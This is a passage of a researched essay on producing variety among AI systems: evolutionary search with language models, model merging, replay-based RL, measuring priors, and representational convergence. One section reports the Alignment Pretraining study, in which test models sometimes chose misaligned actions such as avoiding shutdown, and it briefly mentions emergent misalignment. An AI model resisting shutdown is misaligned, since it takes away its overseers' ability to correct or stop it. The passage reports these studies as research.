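The experiment used 150 chains of mutations by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the request. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons, while chains of random mutations visited about 143. In 87% of the language model's chains, more than 93% of mutations returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

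The wording of the request had a large and unpredictable effect. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, and "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Results also varied by model, with one chain from Claude Sonnet 4 keeping its first skeleton throughout and one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reaching 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pairing of model and prompt, and used only one simple language. They also measured the programs' structure, not their behaviour, so many of the skeletons from random mutation may have been useless.

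Selection doesn't seem to remove these habits. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches that used four evolutionary systems and five language models. About 30% of the lines of code that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit adjusted a numerical setting. Edits that changed a program's overall design were more likely to raise its score, but the models made them less often.

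An archive can store only what the variation operator generates. If a model almost never writes programs of a certain kind, the cells for those programs will probably stay empty however long the search runs. The search is still more likely to fill them than repeated sampling is, because each parent gives the model a different starting point, and an unusual parent may prompt a program that the model would not have written unaided.

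### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share one memory and take turns running one instruction at a time. Each tries to crash the others, for instance by overwriting their code, and the last one running wins. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated all the warriors. The descriptors were the number of parallel processes a warrior started and the amount of memory it used.

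In the first experiment, each search evolved a warrior against one of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these warriors beat 89.1% of the human-written ones, while a set chosen by taking the best of eight samples beat 22.1%. However, the searches tried many more candidates, with 1,000 mutations per opponent. The evolved warriors were also specialists, each beating or tying with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors on average.

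The second experiment ran in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers repeated this from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had never faced. They also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but not in their source code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate species develop similar traits through different genes.

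The convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. The comparison of source code relied on text embeddings, so the remaining variety might be in how the programs were written and not in how they worked. All 96 runs used GPT-4.1 mini, so the programs may have converged because Core War has one good general strategy or because the model kept proposing the same one. Repeating the experiment with other models would help separate these explanations.

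The archive improved the search, as the warriors became significantly weaker when the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell. *CodeEvolve* (2025) likewise reports that an open-source coding system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. It also reports that moving programs between islands too often reduced diversity.

### Four different models in one search

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) argue in *DEI* that a single model's blind spots become permanent gaps in the archive. To fill the gaps, they ran four Digital Red Queen searches in parallel, each using a different model (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5). After each round, every search sent its champion to the other three, which used it as an opponent and added it to their own archives if its cell was empty.

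Donaghy and Rastogi compared this set-up with one model searching alone and with four copies of one model. The single search made 250 calls to its model per round, and each of the four parallel searches made 62, so the totals were almost equal. At the end, the researchers merged the four archives and kept the best warrior in each cell. Coverage here is the share of cells filled.

| Search | Coverage | QD-score |
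|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies covered slightly less than one model alone, so running several searches in parallel does not explain the wider coverage of the mixed group. The exchange of champions also suggests that the models tended to find different solutions. Between 42% and 48% of champions from a different model landed in an empty cell, compared with 9% to 35% of those from a copy.

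The size of the gain is uncertain. The averages seem to come from only a few runs, though the paper does not give the number, and one result for a single model has no margin of error. According to the caption of a QD-score graph, four copies had the highest score through the final round, which contradicts the table. The QD-scores also may not be on a common scale, because a warrior's fitness depends on its opponents and each set-up produced its own opponents. In both the caption and the table, the different models had the best coverage. But the result for four copies is a single figure for all the models, so it doesn't show whether the mixed group covered more than four copies of the best model.

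OpenAI and Anthropic had already produced this variety by training their models separately, and the search only gave each model's habits a place in the archive. The result supports Singer and Garzino Demo's emphasis on constitution, at least for the kinds of warrior the grid could distinguish. Donaghy and Rastogi note that AlphaEvolve also mixes models, but only a larger and a smaller one from the same family, to balance speed and quality.

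*MadEvolve* (2026) describes searches for algorithms in cosmology that used seven models from Google and OpenAI. About 27.9% of the mutations from its larger models improved a program, compared with 26.3% from its smaller ones, and no single model dominated. Several models were therefore useful, but these rates don't measure whether they found different kinds of solution.

### Merging models

A search can also treat whole language models as its population. Training each new candidate would take far too much compute, so these searches make new models by merging old ones. Suppose developers have fine-tuned one base model twice, once on coding and once on mathematics. For every weight, a merge takes the change that each fine-tuning made and adds a share of both changes to the base:

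new weight = base weight + a × (change from coding) + b × (change from mathematics).

If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in the coding model and 0.90 in the mathematics model, and a and b are both 0.5, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 1.05. The merged model often works and has some of both skills, without further training.

Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* describes CycleQD, a quality-diversity search that uses merging as its variation operator. CycleQD started with three versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one expert in coding, one in databases and one in operating systems. Each skill in turn serves as the fitness score, while the other two serve as descriptors. CycleQD also mutates the merged models by splitting their weights into components and adjusting the strength of some components.

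The search produced hundreds of models. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) reports that the method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model by then. But a grid of test scores does not distinguish models by how they solve problems. Two models that each solve 60% of the coding problems look the same on that skill, even if one solves the problems that the other fails.

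### How AC/DC evolves models and tasks

AC/DC records which problems each model solves. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, describe a search that starts with at least three fine-tuned versions of one base model, such as a general assistant, a coding model and a mathematics model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Merge pairs of models from the archive and mutate the results.
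2. Give each new model the current set of tasks, and record a 1 for each task it solves and a 0 for each one it fails. This list is its skill vector.
3. Discard models that another language model judges to be writing gibberish.
4. Use dominated novelty search on the skill vectors to decide which models stay in the archive.
5. Every few generations, have a larger language model write new tasks, and test the archive on them.

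Suppose that model A's skill vector on six tasks is 111100, B's is 111000 and C's is 000011. B solves more tasks than C, but A already solves every task that B solves. If there is room for two models, the search keeps A and C, which together solve all six tasks, whereas A and B would solve only four.

The larger model writes each new task by altering an old one. It makes a harder version if most of the population can solve the old task and an easier one if few can, and it may also write a new variant. A judge model rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. The larger model also has to attempt its own task, which exposes errors in the question or in the code that marks the answers. The search drops tasks that no model can solve. When three reviewers checked 47 of the tasks, they rated 97.8% as correct and 68.9% as unlike those in standard benchmarks.

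After the last generation, the system picks three or eight models that together solve as many of its tasks as possible. It doesn't use benchmark results to choose them, so the benchmarks fairly test whether the differences carry over to other problems.

### Eight models against eight samples

The most useful baseline in the study is the general assistant alone, sampled eight times at temperature 0.7. If the evolved models differ only as much as repeated samples do, they should solve no more problems than this baseline. Coverage in the table is the share of benchmark questions that at least one attempt answers correctly. For the single-answer score, the system must choose one of the eight answers. Both columns give the evolved models' advantage in percentage points.

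| Base model | Coverage | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.04 | +0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.61 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.54 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.04 | +7.92 |

The average gain in coverage is 2.04 points, but most of it comes from DeepSeek. The three Qwen families gain only 0.37 points on average, and one of them does worse than repeated sampling. The single-answer gains in the table average 1.98 points, but the paper reports an average of 1.05. The baseline could have been stronger, since other studies found that personas and direct requests for alternatives produce more varied answers than temperature does.

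Some of the gain may have nothing to do with variety. Coverage also rises when individual models become more accurate, and in the paper, merging also produced better single models. Shorter answers helped too. The search limited answers to 512 tokens, while the benchmarks allowed 1,024. On one physics question, most baseline answers were too long, and an evolved model answered correctly with a shorter one.

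There is some evidence of real specialisation. In one population, a model with unremarkable overall accuracy answered chemistry questions that none of the others could, while the eight samples from the general assistant had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses across subjects. Other differences were superficial, as when three evolved models wrote a program using the same algorithm in different coding styles.

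Whether the evolved groups outperform larger models depends on choosing the right answer from the group. Eight evolved Qwen2.5 models had 9.78 points more coverage than a single attempt by a Qwen2.5 model about ten times the size of each, but scored 1.11 points lower than the large model when the system had to settle on one answer. Averaged over the four model families, the groups of eight scored 2.99 points higher than a single attempt by GPT-4o on coverage and 7.17 points lower on single answers.

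Quality-diversity selection contributed modestly. Removing it lowered the coverage of eight models by 0.88 points, while removing all the evolutionary components lowered it by 7.02. In another comparison, evolving the tasks along with the models added 3.62 points over a fixed set of tasks.

Merging also limits how different the models can be. All the starting models must be fine-tuned from the same base, because the weights of separately trained networks don't naturally correspond. Every model that merging produces therefore shares the same pre-training, and the method can't use the kind of difference that made the mixed group in Core War successful. Dai and colleagues found that even versions of one base merge poorly if fine-tuning has moved them far apart. They add that merging mostly recombines skills the starting models already have.

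### Keeping several strategies in one model

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more reliable by narrowing it to a few of the methods it could already use. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) measured this in a small Qwen model that translates questions into SQL database queries. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 25.3% of test questions correctly on the first attempt and 73.6% within 128 attempts. Standard reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt rate to more than 50% but lowered the 128-attempt rate to 67.9%.

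EliteReplay uses a quality-diversity archive to prevent this loss. Before reinforcement learning starts, it collects correct queries from the base model for 1,000 questions. A second language model uses examples of these queries to list 24 general approaches, such as joining two tables or checking whether a matching record exists. Each query's approach and certain features of its structure determine its cell in the archive. The search then repeatedly picks an approach that is missing for a question and prompts the base model to try it, usually with a correct query of another kind as a starting point. If two correct queries fall in the same cell, the archive keeps only the shorter one.

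During reinforcement learning, the model also trains on 1,500 queries from this archive. For each archived query,

replay loss = −(logarithm of the query's probability) ÷ (number of tokens in the query).

The replay loss rises when training makes an archived query less likely. Halving the probability of every token in the query, for example, raises the loss by about 0.69. The replay loss has a weight of 5% in the total loss, and the reinforcement-learning loss has the other 95%.

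### Counting distinct correct strategies

A model can solve a question within 128 attempts by using the same method every time, so coverage can't reveal how many methods it has. Moussa and colleagues therefore count distinct correct strategies. A program reads the structure of each correct query, ignoring details such as the names a query gives to tables, and treats each different structure as a strategy. If a model makes n attempts at a question, and c of them are correct and use a particular strategy, the expected number of strategies in a random k of those attempts is

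sum over strategies of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose that 64 of 128 attempts are correct, of which 60 join two tables, three use a nested query and one does something else. A random sample of 16 attempts will almost certainly include a correct join, but has only a 33% chance of including a correct nested query and a 13% chance of including the other strategy. On average, it will contain 1.46 of the three correct strategies.

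The table gives results on the main set of test questions. MaxRL is a training method that gives more weight to hard questions.

| Training | Solved within 128 attempts | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Archive first, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Replay of ordinary samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

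EliteReplay and MaxRL solved almost the same share of questions, but EliteReplay used nearly 50% more strategies. It also retained 62% of the base model's correct strategies, compared with 34% to 39% for standard reinforcement learning, MaxRL and two other methods. Later reinforcement learning erased the benefit of training on the archive beforehand. Replay alone accounts for much of the improvement. Replaying ordinary correct samples from the base model gave 7.4 strategies, and choosing varied examples raised that to 9.1.

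These counts may be too high. The archive sorts queries partly by features such as joins and nested queries, and the program that counts strategies uses many of the same features. The program also counts some very similar queries as different strategies. For a question about which away team scored the most goals, one query finds the highest score and looks up the team, while another does the same and then sorts the result and keeps the first row.

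A test with ambiguous questions is more convincing because it checks the answers rather than the structure of the queries. For example, a request for the average earnings of all poker players could mean calculating an average from individual earnings or looking up one already stored in the database. Within 128 attempts, EliteReplay found correct queries for both readings on 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative training method and 4.2% for standard reinforcement learning. The experiments covered only one model and one kind of task, apart from a mathematics test that did not count strategies.

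### Preserving strategies and creating new ones

Unlike RePPO's fine-tuning of language models, EliteReplay seems to have affected methods as well as presentation. But it starts with methods the base model already has. Every query in the archive came from that model, and the retention measure counts only how many of the model's strategies survive. On the ambiguous questions, the base model found both readings 37.0% of the time, so EliteReplay reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

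The search does collect more than ordinary sampling would have. It increased the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708, mostly by naming an approach and asking the base model to use it. Some of these approaches might have been too rare to appear in 128 ordinary attempts. But only correct queries enter the archive, so a method that the base model couldn't carry out even when asked would never be included.

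EliteReplay also stores all these strategies in one set of weights, so copies of the trained model would share one prior, as copies of the XLand agent would.

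## Whether search can produce different priors

A population can have many strategies but only one prior, like the robots with identical maps of gaits. To judge whether a search could produce different priors, researchers need to define "prior" precisely enough to measure it.

Bayes' rule provides one. For any two hypotheses,

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If two systems agree on what each hypothesis predicts, they will calculate the same likelihood ratio. Any remaining disagreement must come from their prior odds. A prior can express many kinds of preference. In *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality in human language*, for example, simulated learners use Bayes' rule with a prior that favours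 simpler languages.

### A hidden set of numbers

Suppose a program draws numbers at random from a hidden set, which is either the powers of two from 2 to 64 (6 numbers) or the even numbers from 2 to 100 (50 numbers). The first draw is 16, which had a probability of 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second, so it favours powers of two by about 8.3 to 1.

System A started with equal odds, so it now rates powers of two as more likely. System B started with odds of 20 to 1 for even numbers, so it still rates them as more likely, by 20 ÷ 8.3, or 2.4 to 1. If the second draw is 4, the combined likelihood ratio rises to 69 to 1, and system B also rates powers of two as more likely. The table shows the probability each system assigns to 10 being in the set.

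| Draws so far | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% |
| 16 | 11% | 71% |
| 16, 4 | 1.4% | 22% |
| 16, 4, 64 | 0.2% | 3% |

Neural networks rarely contain an explicit list of hypotheses, but the same test works on them. A researcher gives two systems the same few examples and compares how they generalise. If they consistently generalise differently but come to agree as they see more examples, they have different priors. If they still disagree after many examples, one of them may just be bad at learning.

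### Why ordinary selection misses priors

After three draws, systems A and B would get nearly the same score on any test about the set. Most searches likewise measure fitness on tasks where the candidates have had ample experience. Selection then has little effect on priors, because candidates with different priors perform equally well. A behaviour descriptor measured on the same tasks is no more likely than fitness to separate them. The differences between Yang and Park's city models, for example, became clear only on a new task.

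Selection can affect priors if candidates have to learn something new from a few examples and fitness depends on how well they learn it. But a search that keeps only the best learner will tend towards the single prior that suits its tasks. To keep several priors, a search would also have to measure how candidates generalise and keep ones that generalise differently.

### Where a network's priors come from

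A network's priors depend on its architecture, its data, its objective and the order in which it learns. The search methods differ in which of these they can change.

| Method | What it changes | Effect on the sources of a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, personas | Sampling or instructions | None |
| Training seeds | Starting weights, order of examples | Changes the order, but only at random |
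| Novelty search, MAP-Elites | Whatever the variation operator changes | Can change the architecture if the operator does |
| AlphaStar, AZ_db, RePPO | Rewards, and often experience | Changes the objective and the data |
| POET | Tasks | Changes the data and the order |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed model | None inside the model |
| CycleQD, AC/DC | Mixtures of fine-tuned weights | Recombines what fine-tuning changed |

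The methods that can change the most about a network have mainly worked with small networks that learn from scratch. Searches that use language models mostly start from a base model that pre-training has already shaped.

### Searching for architectures

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, showed that evolution can build a preference into the wiring of a network. They started with sparsely connected networks and varied them by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing the function that a unit computes. They gave every connection in a network the same weight instead of training the weights. They tested each network with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2, and favoured networks that had few connections and did well on average across the six values.

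They then compared the best networks with conventional hand-designed ones on three control tasks. The table gives average scores over 100 trials, first with a random shared weight and then after training every weight separately.

| Task | Evolved wiring, random weight | Standard wiring, random weight | Evolved wiring, trained | Standard wiring, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 515 | 7 | 932 | 918 |
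| Two-legged walking | 51 | −107 | 332 | 347 |
| Car racing | 375 | −85 | 893 | 906 |

The evolved networks tended towards useful behaviour before they had learned anything, and this tendency acted as a prior. Training then removed nearly all of the difference in scores, just as further draws brought systems A and B into agreement. However, the evolved network scored only 57 on the pole task when each connection had its own random weight. The search also looked for one good tendency per task rather than a range of them.

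Other researchers have changed a more general prior, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with relatively simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) builds on evidence that this tendency comes from ReLU, the function that many networks apply at each unit, and tests learned replacements that favour more complex functions. The replacements improved results on data tables, on predicting numerical values and on some algorithmic tasks. For images, however, the best learned functions were nearly identical to the standard ones. So the prior can be changed, but where one prior suits a task much better than others, a search for performance alone will probably find it again.

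It is less clear how much architecture matters for language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares 64 models trained from scratch, warns that performance differences between architectures can almost disappear in models with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens if developers tune them carefully. Models with equal scores could still generalise differently, but a search guided by scores on small models might have almost no differences to select on.

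### Teaching a prior through practice tasks

Meta-learning is a more direct way to give a network a chosen prior. It trains a network on many small tasks and adjusts the starting weights so that the network can learn each new task quickly. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes these weights as a learned prior.

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used this method to transfer the biases of a Bayesian model to a neural network. The network practiced on simple artificial languages, with simpler ones appearing more often, and could then learn formal patterns from a few examples. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the idea to concepts, drawing each practice task from the prior the network is meant to acquire. In principle,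 a developer could choose ten different priors and train a network on each.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) disputes that the network acquires the intended prior. If the network had learned a bias towards simple languages, training it mainly on complex ones should have made it worse, but it did about as well. Training on one suitable language could also help as much as training on 5,000. The paper concludes that the network had learned reusable mechanisms, such as a counter, which it needs to recognise strings like "aaabbb" that have equal numbers of each letter. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't easily count.

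Even on this account, practice changes how a network generalises from a few examples, so it changes the prior in the sense of the number test. But a developer who chooses ten sets of practice tasks may not get the ten intended priors. If all ten sets require counting, the networks may end up very similar.

### Training on different text

Changing the training data is the most obvious way to give language models different priors, and researchers have done it in several ways since early 2026. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models on 10 million or 37 million words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a collection that includes dialogue, speech to children and simple encyclopedia articles. They used the same architecture and training procedure for both.

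Neither collection was better overall. The BabyLM model judged grammar better in all 20 matched comparisons, while the *Britannica* model was better in 18 of 20 at tracking objects as a text described moving them between boxes. In the main student models, its lead on this tracking task fell from 19.6 percentage points after 10 million words to 4.9 after 37 million. The decrease fits a prior whose influence fades as evidence accumulates, but the experiment used only two seeds, and scores on this task varied a lot between training runs.

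Models can differ in skills without differing in priors. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models on four collections of text and found that accuracy on ten benchmarks was higher when the words in the training text more closely matched those in the test. Some of the models' apparent specialisation could therefore come from familiar vocabulary.

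### Models from before a cut-off date

Models trained only on old text should differ more from today's models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on general tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

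*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on text from 1700 to 1913. In a test on short descriptions of 2,344 historical events, TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern Llama model assigned similar probabilities to events from all periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other model families with cut-off dates and adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

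These models make different predictions, but much of the difference comes from missing knowledge. A model that has never encountered the word "television" lacks facts, and may reason just as a modern model does once it has them. *Chronologic* (2026) reports a result closer to a difference in priors. When asked to choose between possible passages from the past, modern models could do worse than random guessing, because they gave more probability to answers in a modern style. Fine-tuning one of them on period text helped a lot, so changing this preference doesn't require separate pre-training.

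Levine and colleagues also gave talkie and its twin a few examples of Python code and asked them to write more. Talkie wrote some correct one-line programs. In one case, it turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This test resembles the number test because both models received the same few examples, but the twin had already seen code on the web. A fairer test would use a newly invented notation.

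Keeping models trained on historical text free of modern influence is difficult. Talkie learned about the United Nations from later text that slipped through the filters. Levine and colleagues trained it to hold a conversation by using Claude to judge its answers and produce conversations with it. They note that such feedback inevitably shapes the model's behaviour, and an earlier version wrote in lists after this training. TypewriterLM's developers avoided some of this influence by limiting the answers used for fine-tuning to words from the historical sources and common function words.

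### Changing one per cent of the data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that data can change a language model's prior. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. They then gave the models thousands of situations, each with a choice between an aligned action (in keeping with what developers and users want) and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

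In a test, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. The synthetic text described situations like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no such text. After identical post-training and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained without the synthetic text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with it.

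Tice and colleagues call this tendency an alignment prior, and it fits the definition of a prior used here, because the models differed in what they favoured when the question alone didn't settle the answer. Control in the other direction was imperfect, since adding text about badly behaved AIs raised the misaligned rate to 51% on the first set of questions but had no effect on the second. The study covers only one kind of tendency, and changing how a model predicts an AI will behave may be easier than changing how it approaches physics.

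A model's earlier tendencies also affect what it learns from later training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model's internal activity before that training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its later alignment scores. The choice of examples accounted for some of the rest.

### The case for convergence

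All of these differences might shrink as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If two networks' embeddings place the same inputs close together, the networks will probably also generalise alike. For example, after learning that one mushroom is poisonous, both will rate the same other mushrooms as more likely to be poisonous.

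Huh's team compared vision models with language models using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then calculated how many of these neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although neither had learned from the other's type of data. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

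Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models may come to represent the world in similar ways. Every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer ways work for a model that can do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best of the remaining ways. And when several fit the data equally well, neural networks tend to learn a simple one.

They also show mathematically how a common world could produce a common representation. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from random pairs. In an idealised setting, the similarity that such a network learns between a and b is, apart from a constant,

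log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose umbrellas appear in 2% of scenes and wet streets in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes. If they appear together in 1%, that is 10 times as often as expected by chance. That ratio is a fact about the world, so a network trained on pictures and another trained on descriptions should both learn it. The proof assumes that every picture and description captures the event completely, which real ones don't. Huh and colleagues point out that words can't fully convey what it is like to see a total eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw.

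Developers also push models towards similar priors. Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models have all learned from the web, either directly or through the output of other models. Competition also rewards developers for building the same abilities. The most accurate models already share more of their errors than less accurate ones do, and in two of three MAP-Elites tasks, even elites with very different behaviour clustered in one region of genome space. If there is one best way to predict the world, a search that demands high quality may keep finding it.

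### What exactly converges

The measured agreement is far from complete. The best pairing of a language model and a vision model scored 0.16 on the neighbour measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours typically matched. That is still about 16 times the score expected by chance among 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

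Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement between models rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which inflates the score when researchers report only the best match, as they often do. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairs, then corrected the scores. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure. This suggests that as language ability rose, the models' representations became more similar in which items were close together, but not in how far apart the items were.

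Later studies disagree about the overall structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best layer may have removed the trend, which leaves the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge on a large scale, but that the agreement weakens when the comparison requires distances to match more exactly. More fundamentally, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations of this kind can't establish that two networks represent the same thing.

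The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that models agree on which things are similar. This part also matters most for priors, because a system with only one example will usually apply it to the most similar cases first. But two models can treat the same things as similar and still use that information differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its internal activity began to reveal whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between the models' representations was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

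Usama and Chang conclude that the models process the input in similar ways but do not share ways of reasoning. Those numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 on the same measure, so the models' high similarity before the decision may come more from their design than from what they learned. The later layers also prepare the output, so some of the divergence there could come from differences in vocabulary. In mathematics, the models were more alike on the problems most of them solved, perhaps because few methods work.

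### Questions that the evidence leaves open

The argument for convergence is weaker when data is scarce, which is when priors matter most. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) points out that several accounts of the world can fit the same limited observations, and that observers may differ over what they are trying to estimate. Training on the whole web doesn't settle which theory will explain a newly discovered disease, just as one draw of 16 didn't settle which set of numbers it came from.

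But networks might all make the same guess about an open question if they all prefer simple explanations and have all learned from the web what a good explanation looks like. The ability to change the simplicity bias therefore matters. Networks share this bias because of how they are currently designed, and other systems need not have it.

History can also keep a disagreement from resolving. In the number example, the program kept drawing numbers whatever the systems believed, but researchers choose what to investigate based on what they already consider likely. Singer and Garzino Demo describe the long dispute over whether stomach acid or bacteria cause peptic ulcers. After an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published evidence for the bacterial explanation, which proved correct.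 If all the researchers had shared the same prior, they might have stopped investigating bacteria altogether.

The two skull networks suggest that the order of learning may have a similar effect inside a network. Two systems could then have the same knowledge but extend it differently.

### What is possible and what is affordable

In principle, a search can produce different priors. Evolutionary search has changed what networks do before training, and researchers have changed what language models favour by changing a small part of their data. Convergence doesn't rule this out, because it mostly concerns what systems learn from abundant evidence, and developers can alter some of the biases that networks share.

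In practice, the main obstacle is the cost of pre-training. Tice and colleagues trained models that are small by current standards, and each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $40,000 per model and $40 million for a thousand. A search with a million candidates, which is not unusual for MAP-Elites, would take 20 billion hours, or about 23 years on 100,000 H100s.

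There are less expensive options:

- Varying only the last part of training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their synthetic text only in the final 10%, which would cut the cost per variant to roughly 2,000 hours. But the variants would share the other 90%, much as AC/DC's models all share one base.
- Using very small models. Some of the models that Vaira and colleagues trained took less than an hour on one processor. A thousand of them would be affordable, but nobody knows whether a difference in priors at that size would persist in a model a thousand times larger.

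Unusual data is scarce too. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens for training TypewriterLM and went through them more than twice. The model answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A developer could generate more unusual text with a modern model, but this might bring back the priors that the old text was supposed to avoid. Developers can already make a few models with different priors, but making a large population of them that matches the best current models looks infeasible for now, unless changes late in training turn out to alter priors deeply enough.

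### What a search for varied priors would need

A search for different priors would have to vary the training texts, their order, the training objective and the architecture, because these are the sources of a model's prior. Each candidate's genome could be a training recipe, such as 30% law, 50% biology and 20% fiction, with the fiction first. Mutation would change the recipe, and the search would train a small model from each one.

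The descriptor would come from puzzles that have several defensible answers and are newly invented, so that no puzzle appears in the training data. In the number puzzle, suppose a model that has seen only 16 gives a 71% probability that 10 is in the set. Its odds for even numbers are then 2.4 to 1, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8.3 recovers prior odds of 20 to 1. A hundred such puzzles would produce a profile of what each model favours. Fitness would be the model's accuracy on the same puzzles after it had seen enough examples to settle them, so that the search wouldn't keep models that were merely bad at learning. Using several wordings and several seeds per recipe would help separate a stable preference from noise.

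Iterated learning is another way to measure a prior, and it doesn't require writing down the hypotheses in advance. A model learns from a few examples and produces new ones, a fresh copy of the same model learns from those, and so on. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that in Bayesian versions of this process, the original examples eventually lose their influence and only the prior determines the result. Neural networks follow Bayes' rule only approximately, so this method would give a rough picture of a model's prior.

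Someone has to choose the puzzles, which is a problem with any descriptor. A search based on number puzzles might fill its archive with models that disagree only about numbers. Researchers could test for this by holding out whole categories of puzzle, such as those about cause and effect or the meaning of invented words. If the models' differences on number puzzles predicted their differences on the held-out puzzles, the search would have changed something general about how the models learn.

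## Whether engineered variety can stand in for human variety

Even if a search produced AIs with different priors, a varied group might solve problems no better than copies of its best member, and adding humans might not improve it. Much of Singer and Garzino Demo's case for AI teams relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and so depends on the theorem's assumptions.

### The Hong-Page theorem

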